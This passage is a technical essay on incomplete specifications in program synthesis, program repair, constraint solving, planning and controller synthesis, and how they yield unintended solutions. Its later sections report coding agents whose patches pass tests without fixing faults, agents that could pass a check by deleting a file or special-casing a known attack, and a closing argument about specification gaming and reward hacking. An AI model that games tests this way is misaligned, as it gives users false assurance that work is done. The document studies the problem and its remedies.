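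The standard method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), it began with "sketches", partial programs that a tool had to complete so that they matched a reference program. The result must be right on every input, which is far too many to try one by one. The tool therefore works with a small collection of inputs:

1. Find a program that satisfies the specification on every input collected so far.
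2. Ask a SAT or SMT solver for an input on which this program violates the specification.
3. If there is one, add it to the collection and return to step 1. If the solver proves that there is none, return the program.

In the second step, as *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains, the solver receives the negation of the specification, so "unsatisfiable" means that the program meets the specification on every input. Each round adds a new input, so the loop must end if the number of possible inputs is finite, as *Second-Order Propositional Satisfiability* (2014) points out. The loop may not end if the inputs can be whole numbers of any size.

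Suppose someone wants a program that returns the larger of two non-negative whole numbers, a and b. The specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The synthesis tool can use a, b, addition, and "if" with a "less than" comparison, and it tries shorter programs first.

| Round | Inputs collected | Program proposed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a | (0, 1) |
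| 2 | (0, 1) | b | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | a + b | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | if a < b then b else a | none |

If the author forgets "equal to one of them", the loop stops in round 3 and returns a + b. The sum of two non-negative numbers is never smaller than either, so the solver correctly reports that no counterexample exists.

### Sorting, one condition at a time

A specification for sorting a list of numbers must require more than that the output is in order, meaning that no number is followed by a smaller one. An empty list meets this condition because it has no numbers to compare, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification that required only order.

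The table shows the effect of adding conditions to the specification. The middle column gives the number of outputs that the specification allows for the input (1, 1, 2) if every number is a single digit.

| Specification | Outputs allowed for (1, 1, 2) | Degenerate program that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| in order | no limit | return an empty list |
| in order, same length | 220 | return a list of zeros |
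| in order, same length, same set of values | 2 | list each value once in order, then repeat the largest to fill the length |
| in order, a rearrangement of the input | 1 | none |

The third specification allows wrong answers when a value in the input repeats. The sets of values in (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) are the same, so the program can turn the first list into the second, even though the first was already sorted. If no value repeats, the three conditions allow only the right answer, so an author who tests the specification on lists such as (3, 1, 2) will find nothing wrong. Requiring "a rearrangement of the input" prevents this error because each value must then occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

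For plain numbers, this leaves one possible output. But if the list contains customers sorted by surname, those who share a surname can appear in any order, so an author who wants them to keep their original order must specify that too.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a real case of the empty-list solution, from a test of the repair tool GenProg at MIT Lincoln Labs. The program being repaired sometimes failed to sort, and the tests measured whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. It also produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count towards a limit on processor use.

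### Specifying by example

Many people find examples easier to write than conditions. Suppose someone specifies the maximum function with the examples (1, 2) → 2 and (0, 3) → 3. Every program that gets both right is in S, whatever it does with other inputs. One is a lookup table that returns 2 for (1, 2), 3 for (0, 3) and 0 for everything else.

Preferring short programs removes the lookup table, which grows with every example. But the shortest program that fits is "return the second number", because the larger number happens to come second in both examples. This program generalises beyond the examples, unlike the lookup table, but gives the wrong answer whenever the larger number comes first.

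A third example, (5, 4) → 5, rules out "return the second number". Two programs of equal length fit all three examples: "if a < b then b else a" and "if a < 5 then b else a". The second returns 7 instead of 9 for (7, 9). The author could break the tie by preferring variables to constants, but that would favour the wrong program when the intended function depends on a threshold, as a discount on large orders does.

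No general preference among programs can supply the missing requirement, though a good one makes the synthesizer more likely to guess correctly. More examples help only if they rule out unintended programs. If the intended program returns the larger of two numbers, a thousand pairs with the larger number second would not rule out "return the second number".

### Repair by trial and error

Researchers have measured degenerate programs most thoroughly in automated program repair, where the specification is a set of tests, some of which the buggy program fails. The best-known studies date from 2015 to 2018 and cover tools older than today's coding agents. The field still uses a distinction they introduced, in which a patch (a change to the program) is plausible if it passes all the tests and correct if it fixes the fault.

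GenProg makes random changes to the faulty program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. It scores each variant by the tests it passes, then recombines and mutates the better ones until one passes every test. RSRepair also makes random changes but doesn't build on the better variants, and AE searches in a fixed order. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. The reported figures were 24 of 24 for RSRepair and 54 of 105 for AE.

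In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches, reran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then judged every plausible patch by hand. They had a test that exposed the error in each plausible but incorrect patch they analysed.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
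|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Deletion" here includes inserting a "return" or "exit" statement that skips the rest of the code. Typically, only one test used a feature, and that test failed. Removing the code it exercised made the test pass without breaking any others. Several patches removed faulty safety checks instead of correcting them. One of these patches reopened a security hole in the image library libtiff that could let a remote attacker run code.

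Most of the 414 GenProg patches did not properly pass the tests. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. Everybody understood the requirement, but the scripts encoded it wrongly. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success. This is closer to a solver fault, since the tool accepted patches that failed its own tests. Only the plausible but incorrect patches show the effect of incomplete tests.

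Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality, to see how much of GenProg's success came from deletion. Kali removes statements, inserts returns, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

They also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects where it had produced them. It returned 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it returned none. The stronger specification excluded the degenerate programs, but GenProg found no correct ones to replace them. One likely reason is that its edits could rarely express the right change. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those were in GenProg's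 search space.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) is less dismissive of GenProg. It attributes the gap between 55 repairs and two partly to underspecified bugs and possible subjectivity in judging patches. Its own version of GenProg for Java correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs, and no other tool in the comparison could repair four of those five. That supports keeping GenProg's method as one component among several, although a 2% repair rate is very low.

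### Measuring overfitting with a second set of tests

Judging patches by hand is slow and open to dispute. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used a second set of tests that the repair tool never saw. A patch overfits if it passes the tests used for the repair but fails some of the second set. The term comes from machine learning, where it describes a result that fits the training data but not new cases.

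Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, written by students in an introductory course. Each assignment had one set of tests from the instructor, based on the written requirements, and another that a program named KLEE generated from a reference solution. They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later called RSRepair) on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. They ran each tool on each version with four sizes of test set and 20 random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool.

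GenProg found a plausible patch for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75% of the second set of tests. Patches were better when the first set covered more behaviour. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something in the second set than to fix something.

One student's function was meant to return the median of three numbers, but it returned nothing for inputs such as (2, 0, 1). Guided by KLEE's six tests, GenProg added the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". Only one of the tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. The patched function passed all six tests but returned 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2). The original function had correctly returned 6 for both. With another random seed, GenProg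 produced a function that returns the third number whenever neither of the others is the median, which is correct for every input. Both programs were in S, and the random seed determined which one GenProg produced.

GenProg normally removes unnecessary edits from its patches, but this made no measurable difference to overfitting. That result gives only weak support to the idea that smaller changes are safer. Combining several patches and taking a majority vote on each output barely helped either, because the patches were too similar.

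The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed tests from the second set. The difference in overfitting between students and tools was not statistically significant. But the students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the tools look better in this comparison than they would against experienced programmers.

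### Repair with a solver

A solver might do better than random edits because it works out what the faulty expression should have produced. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested this with Angelix, then a leading solver-based repair tool, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*.

Angelix first picks an expression that is likely to be wrong, such as the condition of an "if". It replaces the expression with an unknown and works out which values of the unknown would make a test pass. An SMT solver then builds a new expression that produces those values while changing as little of the old one as possible. Angelix starts with two tests by default and adds others as its candidates fail them, much like the counterexample loop. But the counterexamples come from a fixed list of tests, so the repaired program is guaranteed to be correct only on those tests.

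Examples can be ambiguous even when the solver is precise. Le and colleagues describe a case where x is 1, y is 2 and the result should be 1. Both "x" and "y − x" fit, and the example doesn't show which is right. If the faulty expression was "x − y", a preference for small changes selects "y − x", while a preference for short programs selects "x".

They ran Angelix on a subset of the student programs and on Codeflaws, a collection of faulty programming contest entries. They also tried two other synthesizers inside Angelix, as well as SemFix, an older tool. The table shows how many plausible patches failed at least one test that the tool had not been given.

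| Tool | Student programs | Codeflaws |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 | 44 of 81 |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 | 76 of 91 |
| Angelix with an enumerative synthesizer | 48 of 59 | 80 of 92 |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 | 38 of 56 |

The solver-based tools also overfit, in more than half of their patches in every case. The 75% for Angelix on student programs is not comparable with the 75% in the earlier study, which was the share of unseen tests that the median patch passed. The data therefore do not show whether solvers overfit more or less than evolutionary search.

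More tests reduced overfitting less than expected. On the student programs, Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the instructor's tests and 75% with all of them. The choice of tests could matter more than the number. For one faulty median function, the single test (6, 2, 8) required a condition to be false, and Angelix generated one that was false for that input but wrong for others. Adding the test (8, 2, 6), which required the condition to be true, was enough for Angelix to produce a patch that passed every unseen test.

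Le and colleagues also blame returning the first solution found. They suggest generating several and ranking them, for instance by placing variables above constants, which would break the tie between "a < b" and "a < 5". On one median program, the two alternative synthesizers ranked variables higher and found a correct patch, while Angelix's own synthesizer did not. On nine bugs from larger Java programs, a vote among the three synthesizers identified correct patches more effectively than any one of them did. The vote could still fail, for example when two synthesizers produced the same wrong patch and outvoted the correct one.

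### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Language models have changed which patches a tool is likely to propose, but most evaluations still accept a patch if it passes tests. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, where an agent receives a description of a problem in a real software project and edits the code, which is graded by running the project's tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 of these tasks. They added tests for code that the original tests never ran. They also had a language model write wrong patches that passed, then added tests to reject those patches. The 30 best agents on the leaderboard, most of them from 2025, had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

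In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text and would fail if the password were configured as a number. This defect is far milder than a deleted feature, and reviewers might disagree about whether the task required the conversion.

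The 20% figure depends on the tests as well as the patches. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark changed the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks and lowered the top agent's score by one percentage point. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two other estimates of the share of passing patches that are incorrect, 7.8% for three systems and 12.75% for one older agent. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues decline to combine such rates because the studies examined different patches by different standards. They also warn that new tests can reject valid alternatives. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that required the official solution's exact details, but they relied on language models to judge which patches were equivalent.

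*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists ways an agent can still pass a test for a security hole without fixing the hole: skipping the code that crashes, disabling the feature, or treating the one known attack as a special case. It argues that such a patch is worse than none because it gives false assurance.

Agents also write their own tests to decide when a patch is finished. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of 619 tasks, distinguishes two faults in these tests. They can check too little, or they can reject correct patches that work differently. In solver terms, the tests are underconstrained or overconstrained.

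Searching more candidate patches can hurt as well as help. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Fan Long and Martin Rinard of two earlier repair tools, in which plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Widening the search made the tools find fewer correct repairs, because they stopped at an early plausible patch. Those ratios apply to the older tools, but an agent that samples many patches and keeps one that passes also has to distinguish correct patches from plausible but incorrect ones.

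### Language models with formal specifications

Replacing tests with a formal specification and a proof removes one weakness of tests, since the program must then be right on every input. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models generate a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification, which they call "vericoding". Their collection has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean, and Verus (a verifier for Rust), of which 10,868 remained after quality checks.

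The model receives a file with gaps where the code and proof should be. If the verifier rejects its answer, the model is given the error messages and tries again, usually up to a limit of five attempts in total. This resembles the counterexample loop, except that the model gets an explanation of why the proof failed, which may not include an input that breaks the program.

Bursuc and colleagues took several precautions against empty successes:

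- A script rejects answers that switch off the proof checker, for example by assuming "false" or using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- The model cannot edit the specification, so it cannot replace the postcondition with "true".
- In Dafny and Verus, some definitions in the specification are available only for proofs, which makes it harder to copy them into the program as a ready-made answer.

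The specifications themselves were a bigger problem. Language models had translated many of them from one language to another, and some translations lost their content, such as when a postcondition became "true" or a function body became a default value. If a specification requires the result to equal median(x), but the translated definition of "median" always gives 0, a program that returns 0 is provably correct. To catch such cases, the team had a language model compare each translation with its source, flagged placeholder bodies in its quality scores, and inspected a random sample by hand.

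The team examined five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were still too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Some of the weak specifications came from the original human sources. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions. The team considered this correct behaviour and regards the weak specifications as valid tasks, though different from the ones originally intended.

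| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

These rates measure how often a model satisfied the specification, so about a quarter of the successes may solve a different task from the one intended. The rates are also for 2025 models. On an older Dafny benchmark that requires only the proof, the best score had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year.

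The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks from another collection. The team reported these separately because their specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of them, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the weaker specifications may not explain the whole gap.

In another experiment, on 157 tasks, the models also received a plain-English description of each task, but their success rates did not improve significantly. The descriptions might still have led a model to write the intended program where the specification allowed a trivial one, but the success rates would not reflect this because the verifier accepts both programs.

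## Repairing the specification after an unwanted solution

When an author rejects an answer that meets the specification, they have to change the specification, or the solver may return the same answer again. They can forbid that one answer, forbid every answer of its kind, or add variables or data so that the specification can express what was missing.

Suppose a ward needs one nurse each night from Monday to Thursday. Ana, Ben and Dee are available, except that Dee is on leave on Thursday. This specification allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 rotas, and the solver returns one in which Ana works every night.

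If the manager adds a blocking clause, the solver can't return that rota again, but it may return a near copy in which Ben works on Thursday and Ana does the rest. The manager actually objects to any nurse working two nights in a row. Of the 54 rotas, 38 break this rule, so the manager might have to reject all 38 one at a time. The single constraint "different nurses on successive nights" removes them all and keeps the other 16.

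A general rule can also fail to fix the problem. If the manager decides that Ana is overworked and limits everybody to one night, no rota is possible, because three nurses cannot cover four nights. A limit of two nights allows 36 rotas, but in 20 of them somebody still works two nights in a row.

The following week, the solver gives Monday to Ana, who also worked on Sunday night. The variables cover only Monday to Thursday, so the manager cannot express the rule that this rota breaks. Adding the rule "Ana does not work on Monday" would fix this rota but would be wrong in most other weeks. The manager has to add the name of Sunday's nurse to the input data and then extend the rule to cover Sunday and Monday.

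### Locating a clash with an unsatisfiable core

With the limit of one night each, the specification has eight constraints: four nights that need a nurse, three limits, and Dee's leave. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. Many solvers can report which constraints they used to prove that no solution exists. These form a core, but some of them may be unnecessary. To shrink the core, the author removes one constraint and runs the solver again. If there is still no solution, the constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. After one pass through the list, every remaining constraint is needed for the contradiction.

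Here the core contains the four nights and the three limits, so Dee's leave is not part of the conflict. Dropping any one of these seven constraints would make a rota possible. The core does not show which one to drop, but the manager has only just added the limits, so they are more likely to be wrong.

A specification can have several cores, and a repair must change at least one constraint in each. A set that contains at least one constraint from every core is called a hitting set. If all three nurses were on leave on Wednesday, the Wednesday shift and the three leave constraints would form a second core. Dropping the Wednesday shift would then be the smallest possible repair, because it would resolve both clashes with a single change, but it would leave the ward without a nurse for that shift.

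### Learning constraints from accepted and rejected answers

A manager may recognise a bad rota without being able to say what is wrong with it. Constraint acquisition programs infer constraints from examples that a user has classified as acceptable or unacceptable. Bessiere, Carbonnel and Dries (2023) note that acceptable examples can come from historical data and unacceptable ones from failed attempts. *Constraint acquisition* (2017) describes Conacq, a system that can learn from a fixed set of examples or ask the user about new ones.

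The program starts with a list of candidate constraints. For the rota there might be six, one for each pair of nights, requiring different nurses on those two nights. The program eliminates every candidate that an acceptable example violates. If an example is unacceptable, at least one of the candidates it violates must be a real constraint.

| Rota, Monday to Thursday | Manager's answer | What the program learns |
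|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben | acceptable | Monday and Wednesday can share a nurse, and so can Tuesday and Thursday |
| Ana, Ana, Ben, Ana | unacceptable | Monday must differ from Tuesday or from Thursday |
| Ana, Ben, Dee, Ana | acceptable | Monday and Thursday can share a nurse, so Monday must differ from Tuesday |
| Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana | unacceptable | Tuesday must differ from Wednesday |
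| Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana | unacceptable | Wednesday must differ from Thursday |

Five answers are enough because the right constraints were among the candidates, as programs of this kind generally assume they are. If the program has no information about Sunday, the manager will accept "Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben" in one week and reject it in another, and no set of candidates fits both answers. Such a contradiction suggests that the vocabulary is too small, though a mistake by the manager could produce the same contradiction.

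*Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) describes a tool that partly addresses the vocabulary problem. The tool learns from examples of different sizes and their input data, and writes a general MiniZinc model and a plain-language description. It also constructs variables that the examples don't show, such as costs or the differences between two values, and keeps those that are useful in a constraint. It could use Sunday's nurse only if that name were in the data. The user can accept or reject individual constraints, but the tool does not handle mislabelled examples.

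A program that sees few examples can also mistake a coincidence for a rule. Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, give the example of two solved 4 × 4 Sudokus that happen to have four different numbers on the main diagonal. The program may conclude that every Sudoku must have this property. Their method tests each such rule by constructing a candidate solution that breaks it and asking whether that solution is valid. A "yes" counts against the rule. If the program rejects the rule, it tries similar rules on fewer variables.

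They tested this on five problems, starting with five valid solutions for each. With the extra questions, the learned model accepted all of the 100 or so valid solutions they sampled for each problem. The table shows the results without the extra questions.

| Problem | Valid solutions accepted without the extra questions | Questions without them | Questions with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 82% | 450 | 808 |
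| Champions League groups | 71% | 61 | 251 |
| Exam timetable | 64% | 124 | 172 |
| Virtual machines | 39% | 145 | 351 |
| Nurse rota | 33% | 189 | 275 |

The learned models were overconstrained but showed no sign of being underconstrained, since none of the solutions sampled from them was invalid. A user who looked only at the rotas they produced would have found nothing wrong. The number of questions is a serious obstacle, though, because no ward manager could supply the 808 answers that the Sudoku run got in under four minutes.

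### Plans that must work and plans that must fail

Planning researchers usually start from an existing model and look for a small change. In *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025) group the methods by what the repaired model must achieve. It may have to make an unsolvable problem solvable, admit or exclude particular plans, make a given plan optimal, or give the whole set of plans some property. Most work concerns the first two. They found no method that repairs a model to enforce an invariant, such as that a truck is never in two places at once, although programs can already check for invariants.

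*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes plans that must work and plans that must fail. For each plan that must fail, the specification's author also identifies the impossible action. The program then looks for the fewest changes to preconditions and effects that make every plan behave as required.

In the parcel delivery model that lacks the precondition "van at customer", the author could supply the one-step plan "hand over" as a plan that must fail, and the full three-step delivery as one that must work. The program first lists changes that would block a hand-over at the depot, such as requiring "parcel at customer", "van at customer" or "van not at depot". Such a list is called a conflict, because the repair must include at least one item from it.

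Suppose the program tries "parcel at customer". The three-step delivery fails because the parcel cannot be at the customer's house before the hand-over. This gives a new conflict, and the program computes a smallest hitting set for all the conflicts found so far. It repeats these steps until every plan behaves as required.

Both "van at customer" and "van not at depot" pass with a single change. But if the van can also drive to a petrol station, the second condition would let the driver hand over the parcel there. The method cannot distinguish between the two conditions until the author adds a plan with a hand-over at the petrol station to the plans that must fail.

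Lin and colleagues measured how often this ambiguity matters by inserting random errors into 15 standard domains. Some errors made the actions too permissive and others made them too strict. Averaged over the published results for the domains, the method corrected 44% of the errors, compared with 26% for an earlier version that used only plans that must work. About two-thirds of its changes were correct, roughly the same as for the earlier version. A repaired model can therefore handle every supplied plan correctly while more than half of its errors remain.

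Another test used three hand-made domains. In two of them, the errors ruled out no legitimate plan, so the earlier version found nothing to repair. With failing plans, the method corrected all the errors in all three domains. Most repairs in the main experiment took less than 100 seconds.

Bercher and colleagues warn that changing a model to admit one plan may unpredictably exclude others. They note that most methods minimise the number of changes because that number is easy to measure, though the result may not be the best model.

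These methods ignore an obvious clue, the meaning of the names. A person reading "hand over" would guess that the van should be at the customer's house. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* tested whether language models can use such clues, on 12 of the same 15 domains. It measured repairs by F1 score, which combines the share of changes that are correct with the share of errors corrected. The best model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 without seeing any plans, while Lin and colleagues' method scored 0.49.

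But only 82% of the plans then behaved as required, whereas the older method guarantees 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best result for a model that did see the plans, at 92%, and on one domain both models reached only 6%. The domains are public, so the models may have remembered some of the answers. The paper recommends having a language model rank the possible changes and a symbolic program ensure that all the plans behave as required. That would suit the delivery example, where several changes pass and the names are the only reason to prefer one of them.

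### Making a bad state unreachable

A list of failing plans covers only the plans somebody has thought of. Planning task shielding, which Pozanco and colleagues introduced with the approval workflow, instead looks for the smallest set of changes to the actions that makes a given bad state unreachable.

Only three kinds of change can remove plans from a STRIPS model: adding preconditions, adding delete effects and removing add effects. A repair needs only these changes, and only to actions that occur in at least one plan leading to the bad state.

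Pozanco and colleagues compare three approaches. The first lists all the plans that reach the bad state and finds the smallest set of changes that breaks them all. The second uses a planner to find one such plan, tries changes that break it, and repeats this until the planner finds no plan. The third picks the fact in the bad state that the fewest actions can make true, and removes it from the effects of those actions. They tried variants of each approach on 90 tasks, with a 30-minute limit per task.

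| Approach | Tasks solved | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| list up to 100 plans, then compute the changes | 49 | may miss other plans |
| search, fewest changes first | 42 | slow when many changes are necessary |
| search, following one line of changes at a time | 43 | 79% more changes on average than the search above |
| remove the effects that produce one fact | 90 | 48% more changes than necessary on the artificial tasks |

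Listing up to 10,000 plans gives the smallest repair if that covers them all, but this version ran out of memory on 43 tasks.

The repairs can themselves be unintended solutions. In a domain about stacking blocks, some repairs made an action require that block d be on top of itself, which can never happen, so a single change removed the action from the model. Pozanco and colleagues suggest restricting the list of permitted changes to prevent this.

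More seriously, the definition does not require any legitimate plan to keep working after the repair. In the approval workflow, the third approach could remove "approval granted" from the effects of direct approval. No application could then be both escalated and approved, because direct approval would no longer approve anything. This is a single change, as is the sensible repair of requiring a safe client.

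The author can tell these repairs apart by testing each against two plans that must still work, one that approves a safe client and one that escalates a client there are concerns about. Disabling approval breaks the first plan, and no longer recording escalations breaks the second. Requiring a safe client leaves both plans working.

### Repairing a controller's specification

In controller synthesis, an over-broad rule makes the specification unrealizable. The synthesis tool can then produce a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to make every possible controller violate the specification. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the counter-strategy to propose additional assumptions about the environment that rule it out.

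In one of their examples, the controller must keep issuing valid grants, but no grant is valid while the environment's "clear" signal is on. The environment wins by keeping both "request" and "clear" on forever. Assuming that requests repeatedly pause rules out this strategy, but the environment can still win by varying the requests while keeping "clear" on. The new strategy is only a slight variation on the old one, like the manager's near-identical rotas.

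Two of the program's repairs imply that "clear" is never on. They make the specification realizable, but Alur and colleagues caution that this may not be what the designer intended. A third repair forbids "clear" only during a step with no request and the step after it, and also assumes that requests pause again and again. The program discards assumptions that contradict the existing ones, since any controller would satisfy a specification whose assumptions cannot all hold.

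Experience with a running system can also require weakening an assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) considers an arbiter that must eventually grant each request for a shared bus but must grant nothing while the bus is locked. Its specification assumes that the bus is never locked, and this assumption fails when somebody locks it. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the guarantee about locked buses. Assuming instead that the bus is always eventually unlocked keeps every guarantee, because the arbiter can wait until then to grant requests.

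They mention another repair that leaves the written guarantees unchanged: assuming that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. But this assumption is logically equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter grants nothing while the bus is locked. If the bus stayed locked, the arbiter could win only by granting access, which would break the assumption. The well-separation test is therefore still necessary after a repair.

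Replacing all assumptions and guarantees with "true" would count as a repair under the basic definition. Georgescu and colleagues therefore prefer repairs that keep stronger guarantees. Their program kept all the original guarantees in five case studies, while simply deleting formulas lost some guarantees in three of the five.

### Checks to rerun after each change

A repair can undo an earlier one, so the author should keep every answer that anybody has accepted or rejected. After each change, a sensible routine is to:

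1. test all the stored answers against the new specification
2. ask for any solution, and compute a core if there is none
3. ask for an answer that the old version admits and the new one excludes, and for one that only the new version admits
4. look at some fresh solutions, including extreme ones
5. repeat the vacuity and mutation tests, and the well-separation test for a controller

The third check compares the solutions that are possible before and after the change. When the manager replaces the limit of two nights with "different nurses on successive nights", the solver can find 20 rotas that are no longer possible and none that are newly possible. Comparing all the plans of two planning models is much harder in general, but a planner can still search for individual differences. Lin and colleagues generated their test plans this way.

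The author can reasonably stop revising the specification when the stored answers all come out right, the third check finds only intended differences, and a batch of fresh solutions prompts no new objection. The batch size is best set beforehand.

No tool can determine whether a new assumption is true of the real environment, or which of several equally small repairs the author meant. The author must also decide whether a rejected answer was unacceptable or only undesirable. If two nurses fall ill, the ward may prefer to have someone work two nights in a row rather than leave a night uncovered. In that case, the rule against successive nights belongs in the objective, as a penalty to minimise, while the requirement for a nurse every night remains a constraint.

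## What solvers show about specification gaming without a learned agent

The repairs in the previous section changed the specification and left the solver alone, because the solver had worked correctly. Researchers who train AI systems are often in the same position. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Most of their examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm learned to flip the red block over instead of stacking it.

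### Four solver cases under the definition

The definition of specification gaming doesn't mention learning, so it can apply to solvers too. Dantzig's diet of 200 bouillon cubes a day met every limit he had entered. The robot truck reached its factory and left a trail of oil that blocked the animals. The maze robot satisfied its specification by parking where the obstacle had to go. Repair tools such as GenProg made failing tests pass by deleting the feature under test.

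The diet, the parked robot and the deleted features are clear cases of specification gaming. Their users wanted edible meals, a robot that keeps travelling and a working program, and didn't get them. The truck is harder to classify because its user wanted a truck at the factory and got one. Its plan counts as gaming only if the "intended outcome" includes everything the user would have wanted left undisturbed. AI safety researchers often treat such side effects as a separate problem, but in both situations the answer is in S, the set the specification admits, and outside I, the set its author would accept.

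A newer definition fits solvers less well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under an evaluation function. A SAT solver without an objective has no scores to compare. Every assignment either satisfies the formula or does not, so an unintended solution does no better than an intended one.

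### When the search favours the unintended answer

The ward manager's first specification allowed two good shifts and one bad one. The solver could return any of the three until the manager asked for the lowest cost, which forced it to return the bad one. An objective can also steer the search away from bad answers, as minimising the number of sittings did for the faulty exam timetable. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in objective unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. When only single timetables are compared, minimising sittings passes this test and maximising them fails it, because every bad timetable has more sittings than any good one.

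A vacuous pass in model checking involves no such selection, because the model checker examines a system that somebody has already designed. Calling such a pass specification gaming would be misleading, since no search exploited the weak property.

The same weakness becomes exploitable when a program can keep producing candidates until one passes, as a synthesis tool does. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a similar danger in software that runs language-model agents and uses automatic checks to decide when a task is finished. If a check on a file passes when the file is missing, an agent can pass the check by deleting the file.

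Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such checks in code that had shipped and passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of known references, so it never examined an invented case that cited an unknown series of law reports. After repairs, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in the original test collection but accepted 23.3% of outputs with new kinds of damage. These figures don't show how often agents exploit faulty checks.

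### Why an incomplete specification and a search are enough

The solver cases support a short argument. Suppose a specification admits at least one answer that its author would reject, and a search returns some member of S without any information about I beyond the text. The search can then return an unintended solution. If it maximises a score f, it must return one whenever

max f over S \ I > max f over S ∩ I,

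that is, whenever the best unintended answer scores higher than the best intended one.

Solvers can produce unintended solutions without training, intent or self-preservation. A typical SAT solver gives a variable a value, works out the consequences, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Many solvers also "learn" clauses along the way, but these only record consequences of the formula. No step represents what the author wanted or protects the solver from being switched off.

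The solver cases show that an incomplete specification and a search are enough for specification gaming, but they do not rule out additional causes in other cases. A trained agent could game a specification for the same reason as a solver and also have goals that make the problem worse.

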